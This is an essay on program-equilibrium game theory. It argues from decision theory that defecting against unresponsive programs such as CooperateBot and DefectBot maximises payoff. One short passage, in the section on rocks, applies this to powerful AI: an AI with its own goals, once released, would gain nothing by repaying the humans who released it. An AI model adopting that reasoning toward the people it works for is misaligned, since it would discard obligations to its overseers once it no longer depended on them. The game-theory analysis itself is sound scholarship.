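# CooperateBot and DefectBot: why an agent should not concede to programs that ignore its behaviour

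## Program games, CooperateBot and DefectBot

CooperateBot and DefectBot are the two simplest programs that can play the Prisoner's Dilemma. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. Both belong to the theory of program games (also known as open-source games), in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code and then returns an action. Such games are mostly interesting because programs can use the source code they receive, for instance to cooperate only with opponents that cooperate back. CooperateBot and DefectBot are unresponsive programs, meaning that they ignore the source code and act the same way however the opponent behaves.

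In one match, your program receives the opponent's code, which, apart from its header, is the single line `return C`. The opponent will cooperate whether your program cooperates or defects. If your program cooperates, the result is mutual cooperation, which people who design these programs usually hope for. Whether it should cooperate depends on the payoffs and on what exactly a player in a program game is choosing between.

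### Payoffs and dominance

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose separately whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Four letters stand for the payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, the condition that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also use. With the customary values T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the game looks like this (your payoff comes first in each cell):

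| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Because defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. But the opponent can reason the same way, and if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

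Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists two further arguments for defecting. First, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Second, defecting is the cautious choice, because a defector is sure of at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. Howard considered dominance a more powerful argument than either.

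The dominance argument compares the two rows of the table one column at a time, which means it holds the opponent's action fixed while yours varies. That is reasonable when two people choose in separate rooms, but less obviously so when the opponent can read the procedure you use to choose.

### Choosing programs instead of actions

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the program game its standard formal treatment. In its example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would like to keep their own space closed while the other shares, so the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The programmers submit programs in an agreed language, and a computer runs them. Every program must stop and return an action whatever the other program is, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops.

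"Naively," as Tennenholtz puts it, one might consider only the programs that name an action directly, which he writes as DO(coop) and DO(defect). These are CooperateBot and DefectBot under other names. In ordinary code they look like this:

```
def CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

def DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

The argument `opponent` holds the other program's source code, but neither program uses it. Duclaux and colleagues assume that players may always submit such constant programs. The program game then contains the original game, since two players who choose only between CooperateBot and DefectBot face exactly the four outcomes in the table above.

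Two other programs will serve for contrast. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is an exact copy of its own, and otherwise defects. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. (Two FairBots do cooperate with each other, which is surprising and takes a theorem of mathematical logic to establish.)

FairBot is a conditional cooperator in the full sense, since its action depends on what the opponent does. CliqueBot's action depends only on the text of the opponent's code. It cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program, as DefectBot would. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that one added comment is enough to make two otherwise identical copies defect against each other.

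A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could have earned more by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium. Against DefectBot, any program gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, so neither player can earn more than 1 by switching programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

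Two CooperateBots do not form a program equilibrium, because each player gets 3 and could get 5 by submitting DefectBot instead. CooperateBot cannot be part of any other program equilibrium either. If one player submits it, the other does best by submitting a program that defects against it, which gets 5. The first player then gets 0, and would get at least 1 by switching to DefectBot.

Two CliqueBots are also an equilibrium, and they cooperate. In Tennenholtz's proof, the two files match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the files no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the deviating player gets at most 1. The deviating player cannot get the 5 points used in the dominance argument, because switching to a program that defects (the bottom row of the table) also makes the other program defect (the right-hand column).

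Against CooperateBot and DefectBot, though, no change of program moves you into another column. Here the assumption behind the dominance argument is simply true.

Critch paraphrases the definition of program equilibrium more strictly, as a pair of programs in which replacing either one would *lower* the payoff of the player who replaced it. Two CliqueBots meet this condition. Two DefectBots do not, because a player who replaced DefectBot with FairBot, or with any other program that defects against DefectBot, would still get 1 point. Mutual defection between DefectBots is therefore an equilibrium only in the weaker sense that neither player can gain by switching programs.

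Being part of an equilibrium is also only a weak reason to recommend a program. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as they could get against an opponent trying to minimise their payoff. With the values above, that minimum is 1 point, so there are equilibria in which both players get 3, both get 1, or both get any amount in between. Judging a program requires looking at how it does against particular opponents.

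### What "unexploitable" guarantees

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. An unexploitable program never receives the payoff S, but it can receive any of the other three, so with these values the property guarantees only that the program scores at least 1 point in every match.

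The following table shows the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top. The payoffs follow from the definitions.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Most that any program can get* | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

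CooperateBot is exploitable, and both DefectBot and CliqueBot exploit it. DefectBot, CliqueBot and FairBot are unexploitable, though for FairBot this assumes that its proof system proves only true statements. But against some opponents, each of these three gets a lower payoff than a different program could.

DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates, but it gets only 1 against FairBot, while a conditional cooperator gets 3. FairBot, in turn, fails to exploit CooperateBot. It can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates in return and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. The definition of "unexploitable" does not cover this failure, because no opponent has taken advantage of FairBot.

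Rubinstein (1998), in the chapter *Computability Constraints in Games*, distinguishes between a program's action being the best reply to the opponent's action and the program itself being the best reply to the opponent's program. DefectBot always meets the first standard, because defection is the best reply to either action. By the second standard it is a poor choice against FairBot, because submitting DefectBot causes FairBot to defect. The two standards agree against CooperateBot and DefectBot, since these opponents act the same way whichever program they face.

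We can't expect a program to do well against every opponent. No single program can even match the bottom row of the table, because only an exact copy of CliqueBot gets 3 from CliqueBot, and that copy gets only 1 from FairBot. Barasz and colleagues give the general reason, which is that for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with all others. FairBot's failure against CooperateBot is different, because CooperateBot cooperates with every program, so any program that defects against it gets the extra 2 points.

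### Where the two programs come from

The programs CooperateBot and DefectBot existed before they had those names. In the theory of repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly and react to each other's past moves, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection are called AllC and AllD, as in Grim (1997). The one-shot version, where programs can read each other's code, dates back to the 1980s.

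In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) considered players as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that exchange numerical encodings of themselves before the game begins. He argued that a rational player has to cope with opponents who reason differently from itself. He compared a player who can't to a bridge expert who usually loses, then explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Barasz and colleagues quote his statement that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents."

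Binmore's remark is an early statement of the case for defecting against CooperateBot, but it gives no reason to cooperate with any other program. DefectBot satisfies it perfectly well, and as Barasz and colleagues point out, Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

Howard used Binmore's idea to make sense of an argument that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had discussed in 1966. According to the argument, two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players should prefer mutual cooperation. Howard wanted to avoid what he called the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, so he replaced the players with programs and imagined a tournament between them.

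A program could simulate its opponent and then choose the best reply, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. Howard observed that the simulation also seems pointless, since defection is the best reply to whatever it would reveal. DefectBot implements this dominance argument: it always defects, without simulating its opponent.

Howard then showed that another program, MIRROR, does better. MIRROR is CliqueBot under an earlier name, and it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Howard entered five MIRRORs and five unconditional defectors in a round-robin tournament with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A defector gets 1 point from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. The drawback, which Howard also saw, is that adding a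 few spaces to the code produces a new type that will not cooperate with the old one.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept of program equilibrium and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. But Howard reports in a note that, just before his article went to print, he learned that the economist R. P. McAfee had independently established the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

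In 1998, self-recognition was still the only rule of this kind that Rubinstein considered sound. In *Computability Constraints in Games*, he compared it with the more natural rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which he said is not an algorithm because it does not settle on one action when both players use it. FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating only if it finds a *proof* that its opponent cooperates. If the search fails, it defects, so it always settles on one action.

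The names CooperateBot and DefectBot appear in the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, which grew out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They chose the names to distinguish the programs from the actions Cooperate and Defect. The distinction matters because a program can cooperate in a given match without being anything like CooperateBot. They wrote that FairBot "wastes utility" by cooperating with CooperateBot, and they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against CooperateBot.

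## Why cooperating with an unresponsive program wastes payoff

FairBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot and could have got 5, so the waste that Barasz and colleagues object to comes to 2 points a match. The argument that this really is a waste goes as follows:

1. The opponent takes the same action whether you cooperate or defect.
2. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they include everything you care about in the outcome.
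3. Nothing outside the match depends on your choice.
4. Therefore you do better by defecting.

Against CooperateBot, you choose between R and T, so cooperating earns you T − R = 2 points less than defecting. Against DefectBot, you choose between S and P, so cooperating earns you P − S = 1 point less. Cooperation can be attractive because R is higher than P, but neither program makes both outcomes available to you.

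The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a version of the game in which Rose and Bill each own a cap. Both would gain from a swap, but each would gain more by getting the other's cap and keeping their own. Now suppose Bill will hand over his cap whatever Rose does. Rose will get it even if she keeps hers, so handing hers over gains her nothing, even though it looks like a swap.

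People tend to resist the premise about payoffs because taking 5 points from a harmless program and leaving it with nothing seems mean. The blog post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes this to the usual prison story. Most people care what happens to their partner in crime, so the prison sentences aren't their real payoffs. One reader, who teaches game theory, commented that the numbers in the table should already reflect all of a player's concerns, including any for the other player. Another pointed out that if both players gave each other's payoff the same weight as their own, they could not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each outcome would then be worth the same to both of them.

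The post replaces the prisoners with humans and a paperclip maximizer, an agent that cares only about paperclips and that few people would sympathise with. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans and the maximizer must produce together. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the maximizer gets two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion live and it gets none. The post leaves open what the maximizer will do, but if it were certain to cooperate whatever the humans did, cooperating with it would mean letting a billion more people die for two paperclips. The argument for defecting therefore assumes that the payoff table includes everything you care about, not that you are selfish.

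The argument assumes that nothing else depends on your choice, so it doesn't cover cases with later matches, reputations, or observer programs. An observer program decides how to treat you by examining how you treat a third program, such as CooperateBot.

### How responsive an opponent has to be

Most opponents are neither perfectly conditional nor perfectly fixed, so it helps to have a condition that covers all of them. Let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates if you cooperate, and q the chance that it cooperates if you defect. Then you should cooperate only if

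pR + (1 − p)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, this simplifies to 3p > 1 + 4q, where the left side is the expected payoff from cooperating and the right side is the expected payoff from defecting.

| Opponent | p | q | You cooperate: 3p | You defect: 1 + 4q | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Defect, by 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Defect, by 1 |
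| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Defect, by 1.5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Noisy conditional cooperator | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Cooperate, by 0.6 |

The noisy row uses a figure from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. If one cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.8. Assuming the same holds for defection, q is 0.2.

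An unresponsive program is one with p = q. No such program ever meets the condition. To see this, subtract the expected payoff of cooperating from that of defecting, writing p for both chances:

[pT + (1 − p)P] − [pR + (1 − p)S] = p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

T − R and P − S are both positive in any Prisoner's Dilemma. The right-hand side is an average of the two, with weights p and 1 − p, so it is also positive. With the usual values it equals 1 + p, so an agent loses between 1 and 2 points by cooperating with an unresponsive program.

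The proof uses only T > R and P > S, the two inequalities from which Duclaux and colleagues derive strict dominance. It doesn't use R > P, so the result doesn't depend on how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. Even if we raised R to 4.9, an agent that cooperated with CooperateBot would still score 0.1 points less than one that defected.

Defecting is also better when you don't know which unresponsive program you are facing. If you think there is a 70% chance that it is CooperateBot and a 30% chance that it is DefectBot, then it has a 70% chance of cooperating whatever you do. So p and q are both 0.7, and you score 1.7 points less on average by cooperating than by defecting.

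Conditional programs are different because, as Duclaux and colleagues put it, a player's choice can affect what their opponent does. For such programs p is greater than q, but the gap must be large enough for cooperating to score more than defecting. Since p cannot exceed 1, this is impossible when q is 0.5 or more. For example, suppose a program always cooperates with cooperators and also cooperates with 60% of defectors. This program responds to your choice, but you get 3 points by cooperating with it and an average of 3.4 by defecting. Even if the opponent never cooperates with a defector, p must be above 1/3 for cooperating to score more.

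If the opponent simply matches your action with some probability s, then p = s and q = 1 − s, and cooperating pays if

s > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

That is 5/7, or about 71%, with the usual values. The 80% opponent in the table passes, and a 70% one would fail.

### "If I cooperate, it cooperates"

CooperateBot cooperates whether you cooperate or defect. The argument "If I cooperate, CooperateBot cooperates, and mutual cooperation is a good outcome, so I should cooperate" leaves out what happens if you defect. Its first premise is true, but it only establishes that p is 1, and you also need q to compare your options.

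Part of the trouble is that "if" has more than one meaning. In the simplest, which logicians call the material conditional, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. CooperateBot always cooperates, so every material conditional ending in "then CooperateBot cooperates" is true, whatever the condition. A choice depends instead on counterfactuals, which are claims about what the opponent *would* do if you cooperated and what it *would* do if you defected.

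Asking for a stronger statement doesn't necessarily help. Consider a program that seems to check both p and q. Call it MatchBot, and suppose it cooperates if it can prove "my opponent cooperates if and only if I do", and otherwise defects. This sounds like a good way to tell a conditional cooperator from CooperateBot. But MatchBot cooperates with CooperateBot too, for the following reason:

- MatchBot can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates.
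- Given that, "CooperateBot cooperates if and only if I do" is equivalent to "I cooperate".
- So MatchBot will cooperate if it can prove that it will cooperate, and the proof system can establish this from MatchBot's code.
- By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is "MatchBot cooperates", so the proof exists, MatchBot finds it, and MatchBot cooperates.

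(Barasz and colleagues use the same theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other.)

MatchBot's proof is correct. CooperateBot and MatchBot both cooperate, so the "if and only if" statement is true of their match. But it is true only because MatchBot cooperated, and it would have been false if MatchBot had defected and taken 5 points. MatchBot needed to test the counterfactual version, which CooperateBot fails because it would also cooperate with a defector.

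It isn't obvious how to write the counterfactual version into a program. MatchBot is deterministic, so in a match where it cooperates, "MatchBot defects" is false, and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. A program that has proved it will cooperate could therefore also prove "if I defect, I get nothing", even though CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. PrudentBot avoids this problem by checking how the opponent plays against DefectBot, which defects whatever PrudentBot does.

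### Where the decision theories agree

Philosophers also disagree about which "if" should guide a choice, and their theories can give different values of p and q for the same opponent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories using one formula, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability if you take a given action, then adds up the results. The theories differ only in how they interpret "if you take a given action". Under all three, an agent should defect against CooperateBot, but for different reasons.

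Evidential decision theory treats your action as evidence, so p is the probability that the opponent cooperates given that you cooperate. If you have read CooperateBot's code, you already know that it cooperates, and your own action gives you no further evidence. Therefore p and q are both 1.

In causal decision theory, you evaluate an action by what it would cause. You imagine changing the action, update whatever it causes, and hold everything else fixed. Nothing you do causes CooperateBot to cooperate, so its cooperation stays fixed, and p and q are again both 1.

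Logical decision theories evaluate a choice by everything that depends on the output of your decision procedure, including the actions of your exact copies and accurate predictions of what you will do. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is one such theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises it as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." CooperateBot is not an instance of your decision function and contains no prediction of it, so p and q are again both 1.

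Yudkowsky and Soares also state that the three theories give the same answer whenever your action causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision procedure that produces the action. A match against a known CooperateBot meets this condition. Your payoff correlates with your action because your action affects it, and the opponent's action is constant, so it correlates with nothing.

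Evidential decision theory ignores any action that an agent is certain it won't take, so an evidential agent that was already sure it would cooperate with CooperateBot would never consider defecting. More importantly, evidential decision theory agrees with the other theories only if the agent knows the opponent's code.

Suppose that two schools enter a tournament in which programs can't read each other. One school's programs usually cooperate, and the organisers usually pair them with CooperateBots. The other school's programs usually defect and usually meet DefectBots. If an agent doesn't know which school it comes from, its own cooperation is evidence that its opponent is a CooperateBot. Suppose the agent estimates that its opponent cooperates with probability p = 0.9 given that the agent cooperates, and q = 0.1 given that it defects. It then expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4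 from defecting, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. But the opponents are all unresponsive, so the agent would score more by defecting whichever bot it meets.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection with a simpler example, in which an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of "if", and causal and functional decision theory use the second. In the tournament, an agent that can read the opponent's code no longer needs its own action as a clue to what the opponent will do, so evidential decision theory recommends defection again.

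### Where they divide

Decision theories disagree about whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself, even when you know its code. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin choose in separate rooms without communicating. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory reasons that her choice can't affect her twin's, so defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way. Her twin reasons identically, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. Agents who follow evidential or functional decision theory cooperate with their twins and get $1,000,000 each.

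The causal agent still sets p equal to q. The evidential agent sets p to 1 and q to 0 because her choice is perfect evidence about her twin's. The functional agent sets the same values because one function produces the same action in both rooms.

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain why this reasoning doesn't extend to every opponent that happens to act as you do. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris. Your cooperation matches your twin's because both depend on the same reasoning, as the two answers depend on the same sum, but it matches CooperateBot's only by coincidence, like the colours, because CooperateBot cooperates whatever you do.

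*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that a functional agent stops cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its opponent doesn't share its decision function, for example because the opponent follows causal decision theory. That opponent may reason at great length before it acts, but if the two choose in separate rooms, its reasoning always ends in defection, so for the agent's choice it is equivalent to DefectBot.

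Another case divides the theories differently and shows that "fixed" is ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an agent sees two transparent boxes and may take one or both. Box A contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A behind. When the agent sees that both are full, causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking both, since the money is already there. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents who would take it almost always find box B empty.

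In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent moves first, in plain view, and cooperates only if it accurately predicts that you would cooperate in return. Once you have seen it cooperate, you can't change its action. The same is true if CooperateBot moves first. But the two cases are very different for a functional agent, because only the predictor's cooperation depended on how the agent would respond.

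| Opponent | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, code known | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| DefectBot, code known | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| An exact copy in another room | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A predictor whose cooperation you have already seen | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The causal column applies when you choose an action during the match. If a causal decision theorist were instead choosing which program to submit, and expected to meet FairBot, they would be willing to submit another FairBot, because the choice of program causally affects what FairBot does.

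The main weakness of functional decision theory matters less against CooperateBot than elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. It can be quite unclear whether a complicated opponent's action depends on your decision function, but CooperateBot's code is just `return C`, so its action does not.

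### Programs that are harder to classify

CooperateBot and DefectBot are easy to recognise as unresponsive because they ignore their input. But some programs read your code and are still unresponsive, and at least one kind is arguably responsive even though it ignores your code.

Suppose an opponent counts the characters in your code and cooperates if there are fewer than 500. This opponent reads your program and treats different programs differently, but `return C` and `return D` are the same length, so you can replace cooperation with defection in a program of any length without changing what the opponent does. Therefore p equals q, and the proof above applies. The length rule gives you a reason to keep your program under 500 characters, since a short program that defects gets 5 points and a long one gets 1, but it gives you no reason to cooperate.

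CliqueBot also checks only the text of your code, but the only program that passes is a copy of CliqueBot, which cooperates back. Whether cooperating wastes payoff therefore depends on whether the feature the opponent checks leaves you free to defect.

Barasz and colleagues draw a related but stricter distinction, calling an agent behavioural if it provably treats any two opponents the same way whenever those opponents provably act alike against everyone. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are behavioural. CliqueBot is not, and neither is the character-counter, because adding a long comment to your program could change its action. A behavioural program isn't necessarily responsive, since CooperateBot meets the definition simply by treating every opponent the same way.

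The same argument applies to programs that randomise. A coin-flipper's action isn't fixed before the match, but the first premise only requires its chance of cooperating to be fixed, and that chance is 0.5 whatever you do. You should therefore defect against the coin-flipper too, which earns 1.5 points more on average than cooperating.

Tests for unresponsive programs need a similar adjustment. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a version of PrudentBot for opponents that randomise. This version cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent is very likely to defect against DefectBot. The coin-flipper fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot half the time. The noisy conditional cooperator in the first table also randomises, but it still responds to its opponent's behaviour, so an agent should cooperate with it.

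The most difficult case is a program that ignores its input but contains a copy of yours. Call it EchoBot:

```
def EchoBot(opponent):
    return You(EchoBot)
```

In EchoBot's code, `You` is the full text of your program. EchoBot works out what your program would do against EchoBot and then does the same against every opponent, assuming your program stops and gives an answer. If your program cooperates with EchoBot, then EchoBot cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does, and any other program can defect against it and get 5 points.

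But a functional agent would see a copy of its own decision function inside EchoBot. If that function returns C, both programs cooperate and the agent gets 3 points. If it returns D, both defect and the agent gets 1. So p is 1, q is 0, and the agent cooperates. A causal agent choosing its action during the match treats EchoBot's action as fixed, so it defects. The stored copy defects too, and the agent gets 1 point.

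The functional agent gets 3 points against EchoBot, while other programs that defect get 5. We think whether 3 is a poor result depends on whether the stored text changes along with your choice. If it does, the agent has no way to get 5, since EchoBot gives 5 to other defectors only because the agent cooperates. But if EchoBot contains last week's version of your program, which cooperates with it, and you are now free to submit a different program, the stored copy will go on cooperating whatever you submit. EchoBot is then unresponsive in the ordinary sense, and a program that defects against it gets 5.

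## Unresponsive programs as non-agents, and whether exploiting them is unfair

People who work on logical decision theory often compare CooperateBot to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. If you played a Prisoner's Dilemma against the rock, with the word counted as its move, you would defect, and you probably wouldn't feel bad about it. Many people feel uneasy about defecting against CooperateBot, even though against either opponent you get 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The comparison suggests that this unease is a mistake. To judge whether it is, we need to know what the rock and the program have in common, and whether a person who cooperates with everyone shares it.

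### A rock with "cooperate" written on it

Reciprocity is worthwhile when it secures the other side's cooperation. CooperateBot is like a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. It will cooperate even if you defect, so reciprocating secures nothing.

Agents that follow a logical decision theory are not friendly, even towards each other, although people sometimes think they are because these agents cooperate with their exact copies and turn down $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. A variant of that problem shows why. An entity called Omicron lets such an agent take one or both of two boxes. The small box contains $1,000, and the large one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Omicron has already decided whether to fill the large box, without considering what the agent would do, so the agent takes both.

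It would leave the $1,000 behind if Omicron had filled the large box according to a prediction, and the prediction wouldn't have to be very good. Suppose a predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one, and is right with probability a. The agent then expects:

- a × $1,000,000 if it takes only the large box
- (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if it takes both

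The first is higher whenever a is above 0.5005. The prize is a thousand times the sum the agent gives up, so this threshold is much lower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the opponent has to match the agent's action more than 71% of the time. But the predictor's choice has to depend at least slightly on the agent's, and Omicron's doesn't depend on it at all.

Cooperating with a rock can still pay if most of the agents you might meet base their own choices on how you treat rocks.

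The same reasoning comes up in discussions of powerful AI. Some people hope that an AI with its own goals would leave humanity a share of the universe because agents that understand decision theory cooperate with each other. The usual reply is that people who release an AI when they can't tell whether it will repay them are in the same position as the rock. The AI is released whether or not it would repay them, so it gains nothing by repaying.

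A match against an unresponsive program is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs define the game even if the players can't respond to each other. In the original story, the prisoners are in separate cells so that neither can react to the other. But when you decide what to do, you can treat an unresponsive opponent's move as a fact about your surroundings, like the weather. You should find out what it is, then choose the move with the highest payoff given that fact.

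### A Prisoner's Dilemma with the common cold

Barasz and colleagues expected some readers to defend FairBot by saying that its kindness to agents "that blindly trust it" is a feature, not a bug. They replied with a story. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would normally stay at home to avoid infecting anyone, but then you realise that the virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. Barasz and colleagues asked whether you should repay the virus by going out and infecting your friends.

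They say that the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma and leave the reader to check. The standard values can stand for the ranking of the outcomes, with yours first:

| | Virus stays mild (cooperates) | Virus mutates (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **You go out (cooperate)** | 3, 3: your friends catch a mild cold | 0, 5: your friends catch it and you go to hospital |
| **You stay at home (defect)** | 5, 0: nobody else falls ill | 1, 1: you go to hospital but your friends stay well |

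Your payoffs are in the right order as long as you would rather give your friends a cold than end up in hospital. The virus's payoff is how far it spreads. It spreads furthest if you go out and it mutates, because it reaches your friends and may also spread through the hospital. If you stay at home and it stays mild, it doesn't spread at all. Because a hospital outbreak is unlikely, reaching your friends gives the virus a higher payoff than reaching only the hospital. The payoffs are therefore in the right order for both sides, and the virus plays CooperateBot.

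Staying at home is the dominant choice, and a considerate person would make it without any game theory. "Cooperating" here would benefit the virus by making your friends ill. The labels therefore only show which action benefits the other player, and that action may not be good.

Barasz and colleagues call the example "obviously facetious", and they add in a note that real cold viruses stay mild for a different reason, which is that a sicker host usually gives the virus fewer chances to spread. If so, mutating wouldn't benefit a real virus, and its payoffs aren't those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument still holds, because you prefer staying at home in both columns whatever the virus's payoffs are. Those payoffs would matter only if they helped you predict how the virus would respond to you.

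The more serious question is what to count as a player. The world, they write, "does not come with conveniently labeled 'agents'", and things on every scale from viruses to governments show signs of pursuing goals. If you are permissive enough about what a thing could have done instead, you can describe almost anything as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. A river that could flood your town but hasn't would qualify if you could benefit it at your own expense. Anyone who thinks we should repay every CooperateBot would have to repay rivers, viruses, and many other things that happen not to have hurt us.

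So an opponent must meet some further condition before you have a reason to cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues mention two changes that would make a difference. If the virus were intelligent enough to predict what its host would do, and mutated accordingly, "one might well negotiate with the virus." And if you cared about the well-being of viruses about as much as you care about your healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They say that both considerations apply far more to human beings than to viruses.

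### Being responsive and having interests

An intelligent virus would be responsive, and a virus whose well-being you care about would need interests, so that things could go well or badly for it. We tend to expect both responsiveness and interests from anything we call an agent, so "CooperateBot is not an agent" can sound like a bigger claim than it is.

A thermostat can respond to your behaviour without having interests. Suppose the one in your office turns off the heating whenever someone opens a window. Your preferences, from best to worst, are an open window with the heating on (T), a closed window with the heating on (R), an open window with no heating (P), and a closed window with no heating (S), which leaves the room stuffy and cold. The heating stays on only if you keep the window closed, so you get 3 points for closing it and 1 for opening it. You should therefore "cooperate" with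 the thermostat, even though it gains nothing, because whether to cooperate depends only on your own payoffs and the other side's response.

Someone who helps everybody, including people who cheat them, is the opposite case. They have interests but don't respond to how you treat them.

| | Responds to how you act | Acts the same way whatever you do |
|---|---|---|
| **Has interests** | A baker who serves people who pay | A person who helps everyone, cheats included |
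| **Has no interests** | The thermostat | The rock |

Whether cooperating earns you more depends on whether the other party responds to your behaviour (the column), but whether defecting could wrong them depends mainly on whether they have interests (the row). The rock is an easy case because it neither responds nor has interests. It is a poor guide to how to treat the person in the same column, who doesn't respond either but does have interests.

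Like the rock, that person will do the same thing in this match whether you cooperate or defect, but in every other way they are an agent. They may have thought hard about whether to help people who cheat them, and decided to do it on principle. You might even be able to argue them out of it.

Like the rock, CooperateBot has no interests, but the same is true of FairBot and PrudentBot, which are also just code. The payoffs in a program game go to the players who submitted the programs, so if you defect against CooperateBot, its player gets 0 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues warn that it is "too tempting to anthropomorphize agents in this context", which is a fair answer to someone who feels sorry for the code, but it doesn't address the player's loss.

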